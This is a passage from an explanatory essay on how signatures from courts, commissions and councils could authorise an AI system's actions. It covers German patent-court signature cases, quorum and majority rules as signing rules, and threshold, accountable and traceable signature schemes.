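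*Besondere Aspekte bei der Signatur im Kollegialverfahren* (Steckermeier, 2015) describes how the German Patent and Trade Mark Office organises joint signing. The office applies qualified signatures to about 400 documents a day, some of them decisions by panels of examiners. Once a panel has settled the wording, the software turns the document into a PDF that nobody can edit by hand, adds the names of those who must sign, and sends it to them in turn. Each signs with a personal card, and the software accepts only the card of the person whose turn it is. A member who finds a mistake can stop the process. A superior can open a member's task but cannot sign it. The chair signs last, after checking that the other signatures are there.

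If a member is away for a long time, the office consults the chair or the longest-serving member and chooses another member to sign instead. The software inserts a note about the absence, which the substitute confirms by signing, and the signing starts over for everyone. On paper, someone could add the note beneath the existing signatures, but in an electronic document the note changes the text and therefore the digest, so earlier signatures would no longer verify.

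### One signature for the whole body

Austria's rule, *§ 418 ZPO* as given in the legal database JUSLINE, is much simpler. The presiding judge signs the version of the judgment that goes into the court's files. Another member signs only if the presiding judge is permanently unable to, and adds a note naming both of them. The presiding judge may have lost the vote, so even this signature does not show agreement. It comes closest to certification, although the certifier is also a member.

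US federal appeals courts separate signing a judgment from voting on it. Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, the clerk, who has no vote, prepares, signs and enters the judgment after receiving the court's opinion. The clerk's signature does not show how the three judges voted. That information is in the opinion, which normally identifies a judge who dissents.

A British cabinet decision gives a machine even less to check, because the ministers do not sign the minutes. According to the UK government's *Cabinet Manual* (2011), a guide to how the government runs, civil servants in the Cabinet Secretariat write them. They record the main points of the discussion and the conclusion as the chair summed it up, and where practical they avoid attributing points to particular ministers. A minister who argued against the conclusion is still bound by it. Statutes tend to give powers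 to a Secretary of State rather than to the cabinet, so an order to an AI system would probably come from one minister, with the minutes as evidence that colleagues had agreed.

Certification is the easiest of the three meanings for a gate to check, because it needs only one key. It also brings back the danger that whoever controls that key can command the AI system in the body's name.

### A decision that one examiner had not signed

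The procedure that Steckermeier describes came after several cases in which the Patent Office's electronic signatures went wrong. The best-documented case concerns a patent for detecting touches on a plate. Two companies opposed the patent. Three examiners heard the dispute on 14 June 2012 and announced at the end of the hearing that they would uphold the patent in a narrower form. They put their reasons in writing in August, and one of the companies appealed to the Federal Patent Court, the Bundespatentgericht, which received the office's file only in electronic form.

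Bundespatentgericht's *20 W (pat) 28/12* (2013) describes a file containing three signed versions of a decision, apparently one for each party. Each version had three signature files. All three examiners had signed two of the versions. In the third, one examiner's signature appeared twice and another's was missing, although the text gave three names. The judges attributed the mistake to a lack of checking routines in the office's software.

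A program that only counted valid signatures would have counted three. With a signature list, the gate therefore has to compare the signers and count each person on the roster once. The arithmetic of a threshold scheme prevents this mistake. When A and C combine their shares, at positions 1 and 3, the formula for the weights divides by the difference between the positions. If A supplied her share twice, the difference would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the weights could not be computed. But the scheme could not have shown whose signature was missing, and a German court needs to know that to ask whether the person had a good reason for not signing.

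The signatures were also in separate files from the decision, so the judges could not rule out that the third examiner had signed and the office had failed to pass the signature on. The regulation on electronic patent files required the office to attach signatures to the document, which would have prevented this doubt.

Even the complete sets of signatures had a defect. Each covered a 60-page bundle, although the decision was only 22 pages long. The bundle held two versions of the decision, with different details beside the official seal, and duplicate hearing records and appeal notices. The wording on some pages suggested that the examiners had signed only one of these texts. The file contained 13 copies of the decision in all its versions, and the judges doubted that it was their job to check whether the copies matched. They thought the examiners should have signed a file containing one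 copy of the decision and nothing else.

A companion case, the Bundespatentgericht's *20 W (pat) 24/12* (2013), involved similar problems with a single examiner. His signature covered all eight pages of one file, but his name appeared as signer only on the first page. Another file had the word "signed" and a date but no signature.

Signed bundles would be dangerous for an AI system. Suppose one file contained two copies of the deletion order, with 4,000 records in one and 40,000 in the other because of a typing error. All the signatures would verify, since they cover both copies, and the gate could not determine which number the judges had decided on.

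In March 2013 the Federal Patent Court had reached only a preliminary view. It was considering sending the case back to the office, and the office's president joined the proceedings at the court's invitation. The court's annual report, Bundespatentgericht's *Jahresbericht 2014* (2015), records that on 12 May 2014 the judges used their discretion to keep the case, because the file held at least one copy of the decision that they could match with the signatures of the responsible examiners. The mistakes were also limited to a period when the office was introducing electronic files, and the judges did not expect them to recur after the office's changes.

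Other panels of the same court were stricter. In February 2014 the 19th Senate sent back a case in which one examiner had signed the decision files once and the chair had signed them twice. It held that the chair's extra signature could not replace the other examiner's, because nobody had adequately explained why that examiner could not sign. In August 2014 the 35th Senate sent back four more cases. The examiners had not announced their decisions orally, and the office's software had generated the files in a way that the examiners could not influence. The judges could not tell with certainty from the files whether there had been a decision.

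By then the office had changed its procedure. According to a presentation by the office (DPMA, 2014), since March 2014 it has produced a single electronic decision, even when there are several parties, and the qualified signatures go on that document. The parties receive copies with a separate sheet listing the signature details.

The oral announcement matters because German law treats an unsigned decision as a draft unless the body has announced it. The decision on the touch patent existed once the examiners announced it, and they needed signatures for the written reasons. Bundespatentgericht's *12 W (pat) 36/12* (2013) concerned an unannounced decision by a three-member division of the office to revoke a patent for an exercise machine. Only two of the three members had signed it. The court set the decision aside. It doubted that the document was more than a draft, and found that even if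 it was, two signatures did not show that all three members had made the decision. The court did not consider how the members had voted, although two votes would have been a majority.

The patent's owner got his appeal fee back because the document had misled him. It stated that it had been "signed electronically" and was valid without a signature, so he could not safely ignore it.

### Late and early signatures

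A judge can often repair a missing signature by adding it later, with effect from then on. German courts allow this only within five months after the decision is announced. The Federal Court of Justice applied this limit in January 2006, and the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) followed it in *2 AZB 45/12* in December 2012. The deadline for an appeal starts to run after five months at the latest, even if the parties don't have the written judgment. For the touch patent, the five months ended in mid-November 2012, about eight weeks before the Federal Patent Court first wrote to the parties about the problems with the electronic file.

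In labour cases, the statute itself sets the limit. If a regional labour court has not given its registry the complete judgment, with all signatures, within five months, a party can challenge the judgment for that reason alone. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht, the signature of a member who did not take part does not count unless the member who should have signed was really unable to.

A digital signature has no such time limit. If B signed the deletion order in the seventh month, her signature would verify just as one from the first week would. To apply the German rule, a gate would need the date the court announced its decision and a trustworthy record of when each judge signed.

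Once the five months are over, a missing signature does not necessarily undo what others have done since. In OLG Frankfurt am Main's *21 U 84/21* (2022), a building dispute over floor coverings, a chamber of three judges had transferred the case to a single judge in March 2020, but only two of them signed the order. The single judge then decided the case. By the time of the appeal, it was too late to add the missing signature. The Frankfurt court accepted that the defect breached the constitutional right to have the legally assigned judge hear a case, but it let the judgment stand because the other legal conditions for sending a case back were not met. It allowed a further appeal.

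An appeal court can decide two years later that a judgment should stand despite such a defect, but a gate has to decide before the action, and if the agency has no backup, nobody can restore its records afterwards. This is a reason to make a gate stricter than an appeal court about missing signatures, at least for irreversible actions.

A judge can also sign too early. Within a few minutes on 13 April 2022, a single judge at the regional court in Landshut signed a judgment, a record stating that she had pronounced it on 14 April, and instructions to send both out. On appeal, OLG München considered in *Verfrühte Signatur des Verkündungsprotokolls* (2023) whether the record still proved anything. It held that signing a record means taking responsibility for its being correct and complete, which nobody can do for an event that has not yet happened.

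However, the court treated the record as contradictory, not as lacking a signature, because the same file could have resulted if the judge had pronounced the judgment on 13 April, signed the record that day and typed the wrong date. It therefore turned to other evidence. The judge stated that she had pronounced the judgment on 14 April, in a public session that nobody else attended, and had signed the record a day early by mistake. The appeal court told the parties in a notice that it intended to accept her statement as proof.

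The notice concerned one judge's record, but the difficulty is the same for a panel. A judge could sign a draft deletion order on Monday, before the hearing on Tuesday, and leave it with the registry. The signature would still verify. In the Landshut case, the problem was discovered only because the signing time in the log did not match the date in the text. A gate could compare the two and block the order if they did not match, but a person would have to find out which date was wrong.

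### A German judgment at the wrong gate

Suppose the panel in the benefits case is German, and its gate counts each signature as a yes vote and acts when two of the three members have signed. A and C voted to delete the records, B voted against, and all three sign, as section 315 requires. The gate allows the deletion, which is the right result, but its log records a vote of three to none.

That mistake matters where the law requires unanimity. For instance, a German appeal court can reject a hopeless appeal without a hearing only if all the judges on the panel agree. Such an order carries three signatures, but so does a judgment passed by two votes to one, so the gate cannot check for unanimity by counting signatures.

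The sequence in which the judges sign can do more damage. Suppose A and B sign on Monday, though one of them voted against deleting the records. The gate counts both signatures as votes for deletion and deletes the records. C, who was going to sign on Tuesday, would have noticed that the order lists the wrong group of claimants. His signature was meant as a check on the text, but the gate acted before he could check it.

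A gate that follows the German rule would wait for every judge who took part to sign. It could get the judges' names from the order itself, as the Federal Labour Court did when it compared the signatures with the hearing record and the heading of the judgment. Requiring every signature makes a false order harder to pass off as real, because a thief needs three keys instead of two and one honest judge can stop the order by not signing. But B, who lost the vote, can also hold up the deletion by not signing, because the gate cannot enforce her duty to sign under German law.

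The note for a judge who cannot sign would be a tempting way to bypass her. If the gate accepted every note from the presiding judge, anyone with the presiding judge's key could declare B ill and proceed without B's signature. This risk is tolerable with paper orders, because B can protest and a higher court can review an arbitrary note before much harm is done. With an AI system that acts within seconds, it would be safer to hold the order for a few days after such a note and to notify B.

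None of these settings would carry over to another country. At a US appeals court, a gate that required the judges' signatures would never act, since only the clerk signs the judgment. In Austria, a gate that required all three judges' signatures would not act either, since the law requires only the presiding judge's.

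## Quorum and majority rules written as signing rules

When a signature means agreement under a body's rules, a member signs an order only if she votes for it. A gate can then determine from the signatures alone whether a panel that needs two votes out of three has approved the order. If a commission decides by a majority of whoever votes, the gate also needs a record, signed by the commission, of who was there.

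### Which sets of members may sign

The access structure of the three-judge panel, the list of groups whose members may sign together, contains the three pairs and the full bench. It is monotone, which means that adding a signer to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient. If A and C hold enough shares to sign, they still hold them when B joins. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, make this property part of their definition and find it hard to imagine a meaningful way of sharing a secret without it.

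Signature lists have to be monotone, meaning that adding a signature never invalidates an order. If a gate accepted an order from A and C but rejected the same order from A, B and C, anyone who handled the file could get the rejected order accepted by deleting B's signature. Mathematicians who study voting make the same assumption. Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, treat a voting rule as a list of winning coalitions, and a winning coalition still wins if it gains a supporter.

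A plain t-of-n threshold fits any rule that asks for a fixed number of yes votes from a fixed membership. Two of three judges is such a rule, and so is five of nine commissioners if the law requires a majority of all members, whether or not they attend. Unanimity is n of n. A scheme can often reproduce extra votes or a veto by giving the members who hold them more shares. But thresholds and weights only work if the yes votes alone settle the result.

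### Three votes to two, three votes to six

The commission has nine members, a quorum of five and a rule that a majority of those voting decides. If nobody abstains, the number of yes votes it needs depends on how many members vote:

| Members voting | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 |

In a nine-member body with a quorum of five, three yes votes win against two no votes and lose against six. With fewer than two no votes, there is no quorum and no decision. The same three signatures can therefore belong to a valid order or a defeated proposal, depending on what the other six members did. An access structure must either allow those three members to sign together or not, and either choice is sometimes wrong. Weighting the signatures doesn't help, because the total still includes only yes votes.

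A threshold of five signatures never lets an unlawful order through, since five yes votes are both a quorum and a majority of the nine commissioners. But it blocks lawful decisions made by votes of 3 to 2, 4 to 1, 4 to 2 and 4 to 3. A threshold of three blocks none of these, but it accepts an order that the commission rejected by 3 to 6, or one that three commissioners agreed on without a meeting. A threshold of four blocks a 3 to 2 decision and also accepts a proposal that lost 4 to 5.

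Even if opponents must sign too, a clerk can change the result by leaving out ballots. Suppose each member signs a ballot marked yes or no, and the gate requires at least five ballots and more yes than no. If the vote is 3 to 6, the clerk who assembles the file can leave out four of the no ballots and submit the other five. The gate would accept the order because the file contains five valid signatures and a result of 3 to 2. It can't distinguish the omitted ballots from those of members who were absent.

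This scheme fails because it isn't monotone. Removing signed ballots turned a file the gate would have rejected into one it accepts. A safe gate needs a rule under which removing something from the file can never help the order pass.

### A signed attendance roll

The number of people who took part is still missing, and the members can record it before they vote by signing an attendance roll that names the meeting, the item of business and everyone present. The gate accepts a roll only if it names at least five members and all of them have signed it. Each ballot contains the digests of both the roll and the order, so a ballot from a meeting of nine cannot be used with a roll of five. The gate compares the number of yes ballots with the number of names on the roll, and a missing ballot does not count as a yes.

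If the clerk again removes four no ballots from a 3 to 6 vote, the roll still has nine names. Three yes votes are less than half of nine, so the gate blocks the order. After a genuine 3 to 2 vote, the roll has five names and the order passes. Once the roll exists, the rule is an ordinary threshold, such as three of five or four of six, that changes from meeting to meeting. The gate doesn't need the no ballots, although the commission may want to keep them for its records.

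A majority of those voting leaves abstainers out of the total, so if nine members attend and the vote is 3 to 2 with four abstentions, the order is lawful. The gate must not treat missing ballots as abstentions, since that would let the clerk's trick work again. An abstaining member therefore has to sign a ballot that says so. If the roll has r names, y members sign yes and a members sign an abstention, the gate accepts the order when 2y is greater than r − a. Here 2 × 3 = 6 is greater than 9 − 4 = 5, so the order passes. Losing or hiding a ballot can delay an order but can never cause one to pass. If one of the four abstentions goes missing, for example, 6 is not greater than 9 − 3 = 6, and the gate blocks the order until somebody finds the ballot.

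The clerk cannot remove names from the roll, because every signature covers the full list. Three supporters cannot hold a meeting alone, because they need five signatures. They could ask two opponents to sign a roll of five that leaves out four other opponents in the room. But the two have good reason to refuse, since with the other four they would win the vote.

The supporters might also try a second meeting on the same item with a friendlier group. Any two groups of five out of nine share at least one member, who would have to sign both rolls, and the gate can refuse the second roll unless the commission has formally reopened the matter. A member might also sign yes and then change her mind during the meeting. Her first ballot still verifies, and anyone who has a copy can submit it, so either ballots must be final or the commission must start again with a new roll.

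The extra data is trivial, since each member signs at most twice. The main burden is that everyone must sign the roll before anyone votes, so a late arrival requires a new roll and a new vote. If nine members sign the roll and four go home without voting, the remaining five may be able to decide lawfully by 3 to 2, but the gate will block the order until those five have signed their own roll and voted again.

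The roll can also slightly change the balance of power. The gate counts a commissioner as absent if she sits in the room but refuses to sign. If only five came, her refusal breaks the quorum. Where the law counts everyone in the room toward the quorum, she did not have that power before. The chair could sign a note that she was present, but then the gate relies on the chair's word, much as it would rely on the word of a presiding judge in Germany who reports that a colleague is ill.

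The commission could instead have everyone who took part sign the result, as German judges do, but then an outvoted member could hold up the order, just as an outvoted judge can. With a roll, members sign before they know for certain which side will win.

The roll needs individual signatures because a three-of-nine threshold key would let any three commissioners sign, including some who were not at the meeting, and the gate could not detect this.

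### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent. Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, requires nine yes votes for procedural decisions. Other decisions need nine yes votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Wolfram's *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council* expresses this second rule as a weighted vote with a threshold of 39, in which each permanent member has a weight of seven and each other member has a weight of one.

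A threshold scheme could make 45 shares, give seven to each of the five permanent members and one to each of the ten others, and require 39 to sign. The permanent members together hold 35 shares, so they need four others to reach 39, which makes nine countries. If one permanent member is missing, the remaining members together hold 28 + 10 = 38. Seven is the smallest whole number of shares per permanent member that works. If each permanent member holds w shares, the threshold is 5w + 4, and the members other than one permanent member together hold 4w + 10, which falls short only if w is more than 6.

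This fits the wording of the Charter but not the Council's practice. In 1970 the Council asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was occupying, and two permanent members abstained. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because those two had not concurred. The Court rejected this argument in *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971). It found that the Council's presidents and members had long and consistently accepted that a permanent member's voluntary abstention does not prevent a resolution. A permanent member can still block a resolution by voting no.

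With two permanent members abstaining, a resolution can score at most 3 × 7 + 10 = 31. The Council later passed a resolution agreeing with the judges' findings that would have scored exactly 31. Lord Brockway, in a question recorded in the UK Parliament's *South West Africa United Nations*, put the vote at 13 to nil, with Britain and France abstaining. The weighted gate would have blocked it. Lowering the threshold to 31 doesn't solve the problem, because the same 13 yes votes would still have scored 31 if Britain had vetoed the resolution by voting no.

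The remedy is again a signed abstention. The gate would require nine yes votes and, from each permanent member, either a signed yes or a signed abstention. That rule is monotone, so removing a ballot can't make a failed resolution pass. However, a permanent member could then block a resolution by signing nothing, whereas under the practice the judges described, it must vote no. If the gate instead checked for signed no votes, a permanent member would have to veto openly, but whoever handled the file could delete the no vote.

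The gate would also need a way to determine which rule applies. South Africa raised another objection, based on the Charter's requirement that a party to a dispute abstain from certain votes. The International Court of Justice answered that the Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation" and that no member had proposed to treat it as a dispute. A gate can read such a label from a signed text but cannot check whether the label is right. Human institutions rely on a presumption. According to the same opinion, when the Council's president declares that a resolution has passed under its rules, others must presume it valid. Somebody can still contest the declaration later, as South Africa did, but by then an AI system may have acted on it.

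### The EU Council

The rule that ministers use for most EU laws looks much harder to automate. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a law needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. If fewer than four states are against, the population test doesn't apply. But under this rule an abstention counts as a vote against, so the yes votes alone settle the result, and a gate needs neither a roll nor signed abstentions. This complicated rule therefore suits yes-signatures better than the nine-member commission's simple one. (When the Council must be unanimous, an abstention does not block a decision, as the Council of the European Union's *Voting system* explains, and the gate would need signed abstentions again.)

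No single set of weights reproduces the EU rule, as Kurz and Napel proved for the 28 members and their 2014 populations. Kober and Weltge (2020) showed in *Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules* that at least eight weighted rules are needed if all of them must hold at once, and earlier work had found that 24 are enough. If the rules can be joined with "or" as well as "and", three are enough, because a proposal passes with either enough states and enough people or 25 of the 28 states.

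Turning population into key shares would be impractical. Germany alone would need 4,659,052 shares under the smallest whole-number weights that Kurz and Napel give for the population test. The population figures also change every January. For 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets Germany's population at 83,502,300 and the 65% threshold at 293,905,933. A gate that checks a signature list can load the new table, while a scheme with weighted shares would need new shares each year.

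### Splitting a key for any monotone rule

Weights also cannot express some quite ordinary rules. Suppose a coalition cabinet requires signatures from either ministers A and B of one party or ministers C and D of the other. Benaloh and Leichter prove that no weights can express this rule. A and B together must reach the threshold, so at least one of them has at least half the required weight. The same is true of C and D. Those two ministers, one from each pair, would therefore reach the threshold together, although the rule doesn't allow them to sign as a pair.

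In 1987, Ito, Saito and Nishizeki found a method that handles every monotone access structure. In Benaloh and Leichter's rough description, it splits the key separately for each sufficient set, so that all members of the set must combine their pieces. With n members there can be on the order of 2^n such sets, and in the worst case each member holds about that many shares. For nine members, 2^n is 512, and a computer can easily store that many shares. For the EU's 27, it is more than 134 million.

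Benaloh and Leichter's own method follows the wording of the rule. For "or", it gives both sides the same number. For "and", it splits the number into random parts that add up to it. If the key is 7, modulo 11 as before, the method gives 7 to both pairs in the cabinet's rule because "or" joins them. It then splits the 7 within each pair. A receives 3 and B receives 4, while C receives 10 and D receives 8, which add up to 18, or 7 modulo 11. If A and C combine their shares, they get 13, which reduces to 2, and they learn nothing about the key. The method can also use Shamir's t-of-n sharing for any threshold in the rule.

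The Charter's text on the Security Council requires the five permanent members and any four of the other ten. Splitting the key separately for each smallest sufficient set takes 210 splits, which give each permanent member 210 shares and each of the others 84, a total of 1,890. The weighted scheme needs 45 shares. Benaloh and Leichter's method needs 15, one per country. The key is the sum of six random numbers. Each permanent member receives one, and the ten other members share the sixth so that any four can recover it.

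Not every rule has such a short form. Benaloh and Leichter note that there are far more monotone rules than short formulas, so their method also needs an enormous number of shares for most possible rules. The later *Optimal Multiple Assignments Based on Integer Programming in Secret Sharing Schemes* (Iwamoto, Yamamoto and Ogawa, 2005) uses an optimisation program to distribute shares more efficiently. *Upslices, Downslices, and Secret-Sharing with Complexity of 1.5n* (Applebaum and Nir) studies schemes whose complexity grows roughly as 1.5^n, which is still exponential. Courts and commissions rarely write rules near the worst case, because people have to be able to apply them.

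In principle, members could also use such shares to make Schnorr signatures without assembling the key. FROST's specification covers only t-of-n thresholds, though a member with several shares can take part once with each. A gate that checks individual signatures can implement any of these rules in a few lines of code, without key sharing.

### When a seat is empty

A signing rule that is correct when a body adopts it can be wrong a few days later, even if the same members sign. The US Supreme Court's *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010) concerns the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency that decides disputes between employers, workers and unions. According to the Court, Congress enlarged the Board from three members to five in 1947, raised its quorum from two to three, and allowed it to delegate its powers to groups of at least three members.

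At the end of 2007 the Board had four members, and the temporary appointments of two were about to expire, which would leave too few for a quorum. The four therefore delegated the Board's powers to a group of three, the two who were staying and one who was leaving. Under the statute, two members were a quorum of such a group. The third member's appointment ended on 31 December, and over the next 27 months the remaining two decided almost 600 cases in the Board's name.

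New Process Steel, a company that had lost before the two remaining members of the National Labor Relations Board, challenged their authority. The government argued that their group still had its quorum of two, that the statute allowed for vacancies, and that Congress had wanted an efficient Board. The US Supreme Court rejected these arguments by five votes to four and held that the two members could not exercise the Board's authority. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that a group with delegated powers must keep three members. Its quorum of two allows it to act when one member is absent or disqualified, but not when the third seat is empty.

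Suppose the group had used a two-of-three threshold key. In the last days of December 2007, two members could have signed a valid order while the third was away. In January, with the third seat empty, the same two shares could still have produced a valid signature, but the two members would have had no authority to issue the order. A gate could catch this only if its roster showed how many seats were filled, its rule required three members in office, and nobody disputed who those members were.

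A programmer could reasonably have gotten that rule wrong, because the Justice Department had advised that two members could act, and four of the nine justices would have agreed. A signing rule based on that advice would have let through almost 600 orders before the ruling, while a stricter one would have stopped the Board from deciding cases for more than two years. The programmer could not have settled the legal question, but could have let the Board's ordinary cases through and held back any order whose effects could not be undone.

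### One member in an emergency

Many bodies let one member take small or urgent steps. In the Namibia case, the president of the International Court of Justice fixed a time limit alone. When South Africa asked for a plebiscite and for permission to supply more facts, the full court refused, and the president only passed on its answer. Neither matter was urgent, but the division of work is a useful model because it lets one member take routine steps while the whole body decides anything of substance.

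For an AI system, the delegation can be an order that the members sign under their normal rule. It would name the delegate, list the permitted actions, limit their size and set an end date. The gate checks the delegation once and then accepts the delegate's single signature for those actions only. In the benefits case, suppose the agency is about to send the disputed records to a contractor on a Friday night. The panel's rule could let any one judge block exports and deletions for 72 hours but still require two judges for a deletion.

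A gate cannot check whether a matter is urgent, so protection against misuse has to come from limits on the delegate. The gate should notify the other judges immediately and refuse to let the same judge renew the block when it expires. Otherwise one judge could extend it indefinitely, three days at a time. The harm a thief could do with a judge's stolen key also depends on which action the delegate may order. A three-day ban on exports would do little harm, but a three-day freeze on the whole database could stop people's benefit payments.

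The law may rule out a single delegate. The Labor Board could delegate its powers to decide cases only to groups of at least three, and a software setting could not have changed that. Members should also decide in advance what happens to a delegation if the body loses its quorum because too many members leave or have to step aside.

### Gates that are stricter or looser than the law

Suppose the gate requires five signatures from the nine-member commission. If five members meet and vote 3 to 2 for an order, any one of them can block it by refusing to sign, even though the two opponents have legally lost the vote. If the gate requires only three signatures, any three commissioners can command the AI system against the wishes of the other six. In both cases, whoever configures the gate has changed who holds power in the commission without amending its statute.

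A strict signing rule also favours whoever prefers the status quo. Suppose the gate in the benefits case treats signatures as yes votes and requires all three. Judge B, who was outvoted, can then keep the 4,000 unlawfully collected records in the agency's database indefinitely by refusing to sign, and the claimant gets nothing despite winning the case. The agency that lost may even have configured the gate, since it runs the AI system.

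The best argument for requiring more signatures for irreversible actions is that a court can retry a deletion that the gate wrongly blocked but cannot undo one that it wrongly allowed. Lawmakers already vary voting rules by subject. The EU Council needs 72% of member states instead of 55% if a proposal does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, and the Security Council's permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. A legislature could likewise require five yes votes from the electoral commission to strike more than 1,000 names from the voter roll.

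This reply justifies a stricter rule only if someone with authority over the commission's voting rules adopts it, and neither an engineer nor the agency that operates the system has that authority. The lawmaker also has to consider the harm from waiting, which can be irreversible too. If the agency's 4,000 records leak while the gate is waiting for a third signature, deleting them later will not undo the leak.

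Where the law doesn't provide for extra signatures, a short waiting period is a milder safeguard, because it leaves the number of votes required unchanged and gives members time to notice a forged order. The waiting period still needs a legal basis if it could defeat the order, as it would if a commission had to correct the voter roll by Friday and the system held its order until Monday.

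## Dissents and secret votes

The US Supreme Court decided the Labor Board case by five votes to four, and it published each justice's vote and a dissent by Justice Kennedy, which three others joined. Judges at the EU's highest court may not reveal such a split. Under the Statute of the Court of Justice of the European Union, each new judge must swear in open court to keep the deliberations secret, and Article 35 requires them to remain secret. The court publishes a single judgment, which does not show whether anyone disagreed.

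If judges sign only the orders they vote for, the list of signatures on the deletion order will include A and C but not B. At a US court, readers would learn the same from the opinion. At the EU court, the list would reveal B's vote, which is otherwise secret. An ordinary threshold signature would keep her vote secret, but nobody could find out later whose key shares had produced the signature, even if a thief had used one of the shares.

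Courts differ in what they keep secret. The Unified Patent Court's *UPC Statute* has one article on the secrecy of deliberations and another on dissenting opinions, so a judge there can dissent publicly without revealing what colleagues said during deliberations. German judges must stay silent about the discussion and the vote, even after they leave office. Article 30(2) of the *Federal Constitutional Court Act* (1951) makes an exception by letting a judge of that court publish a "separate vote". In other German courts, the duty to sign incidentally protects secrecy, because an outvoted judge's signature looks like any other.

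### Signatures that identify the signers

Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001), in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, argued that anonymous threshold signatures can encourage cheating. If a company's senior officers could sign away its assets with a "mathematical guarantee of anonymity", more of them would do so to enrich themselves. They instead proposed a scheme in which any subgroup of a body can sign, and the signature proves publicly which members signed. The verifier decides whether those signers are sufficient. A company could require either its chief executive or three senior vice-presidents, and a gate could require any two of the three judges.

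Adding the signers' names to the text of a threshold-signed order doesn't prove who signed it. In a panel of three where two must sign, A and C could write "signed by A and B" at the bottom and sign with their own shares. The signature would verify, and B would be blamed for an order she opposed. Any two pairs from the panel have a judge in common, so at least one of the names must be genuine, but the signature doesn't show which. With a threshold of three out of six, the real signers could name the other three, so every name could be false.

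In an accountable-subgroup multisignature, each member uses their own key to sign both the order and the list of co-signers, so nobody can add a member to the list without that member's key. The combined signature is as short as one Schnorr signature, and signing takes three rounds of messages, one more than MuSig2.

The list also prevents a trick by the clerk who collects the signatures. Suppose the electoral commission needs five signatures to strike names from the voter roll, and one commissioner wants the order to pass but doesn't want to answer for it. She could send the clerk her signature and ask him to use it only if he can't find five others. Micali and colleagues call such a clerk a "guardian angel". If the signers must agree on the list before they sign, he cannot choose the names afterwards. But if a single listed member's laptop fails, or she changes her mind, the others have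 to start again with a new list.

### Names that only a tracer can read

Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, looked for a middle way. In their scheme, called TAPS, the public can check that enough members signed but not who they were. Someone with a secret tracing key, the tracer, can identify them. Their general method adds a layer to an accountable signature:

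1. A and C sign the order with their own keys.
2. A combiner, such as the court registry's server, encrypts their signatures so that only the tracer can read them.
3. The combiner attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the encrypted data contains enough valid signatures by members of the panel.
4. The combiner signs the whole package. Without this step, an outsider could send altered packages to the tracer and learn something from the replies.

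The gate checks the proof and the combiner's signature. In a dispute, the tracer decrypts the package and reads the names. TAPS puts the names inside the signature itself rather than relying on a log kept by the combiner, which also knows who signed. Boneh and Komlo point out that dishonest signers could persuade the combiner to leave them out of such a log or delete the entry.

The general method requires the combiner to do a lot of computing, so Boneh and Komlo also built faster versions from Schnorr signatures. In the simpler of these, a signature for a nine-member commission consists of 36 numbers of 32 bytes each, or about 1,150 bytes. That is twice the size of nine ordinary signatures, but still small enough for any court.

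TAPS also hides the threshold, which is useful to a company that doesn't want thieves to know how many keys they need. A court's threshold is usually set by public law, and its gate must accept only a key that requires two signatures. The public key alone doesn't show the threshold, so somebody trustworthy has to confirm it when the court sets up the scheme.

### What the tracer could do to a dissenting judge

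The tracer cannot frame an honest member. In Boneh and Komlo's security definition, the attacker has the tracing key, the combiner's key and all the corrupt members' keys, but must still be unable to make a signature that traces to an honest member who didn't sign that text.

The tracer learns who actually signed, which endangers secret votes. When two of three judges have signed, their names usually reveal who dissented. A justice minister who held the key could find out who signed each order against the government and deny those judges promotion. He could decrypt the signatures without anyone noticing, because decryption does not change them. Anyone who stole a copy of the key could identify the signers of every past order signed under the same setup.

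The minister could also draw the wrong conclusion. The combiner takes exactly as many signatures as the threshold requires, so it would use only two even after a unanimous vote. If it left out B's, the minister would see only A's and C's and might think B had dissented. B could suffer for a dissent she never wrote, and under a secrecy rule she could not publicly correct the mistake.

A chief judge would be safer than a minister in the role of tracer, but still a doubtful choice if she also assigns cases. Boneh and Komlo suggest splitting the tracing key among several parties. A court could, for example, require three of five retired judges to agree before anyone traces an order. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides both the combining and the tracing among several parties. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability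 via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticises TAPS for leaving tracing "unrestrained" and adds witnesses to it. These designs make secret tracing harder, but a law must still specify when tracing is allowed.

If the law never allows tracing the signers, the court can destroy the tracing key, and TAPS then becomes an ordinary private threshold signature. If the court publishes the key, everyone can identify the signers. A court could do this at the end of a case if it needed secrecy only while the case was pending, but not if its deliberations must remain secret.

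Permanent secrecy is also difficult because a large quantum computer could break the Schnorr versions of TAPS. A court can protect new orders by changing its signature method before such computers exist, but anyone who kept copies of old orders could use one to identify the judges who signed them, even decades later. TAPS seems better suited to a commission whose members face threats from outsiders and accept that an inquiry may later identify them.

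### Proving a hidden count

TAPS counts only supporters, but a similar proof could cover every vote. Each judge would publish her vote in a locked form called a commitment, and the gate would check the total without opening any individual vote. The best-known commitment method, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, works with the same small numbers as the earlier examples, which keep only the remainder after division by 23.

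A yes vote counts as 1 and a no vote as 0. Each judge picks a random number r and publishes a commitment, which is the remainder when 2^vote × 3^r is divided by 23. Judge A votes yes with r = 2 and publishes 2 × 9 = 18. Judge B votes no with r = 5, which gives 3^5 = 243, and publishes the remainder, 13. Judge C votes yes with r = 3, which gives 2 × 27 = 54, and publishes the remainder, 8. The product of the three commitments is 18 × 13 × 8 = 1,872, which leaves a remainder of 9. The judges announce that the votes add up to 2 and the random numbers to 10. The gate computes 2^2 × 3^10 = 236,196, which also leaves a remainder of 9, and accepts the count.

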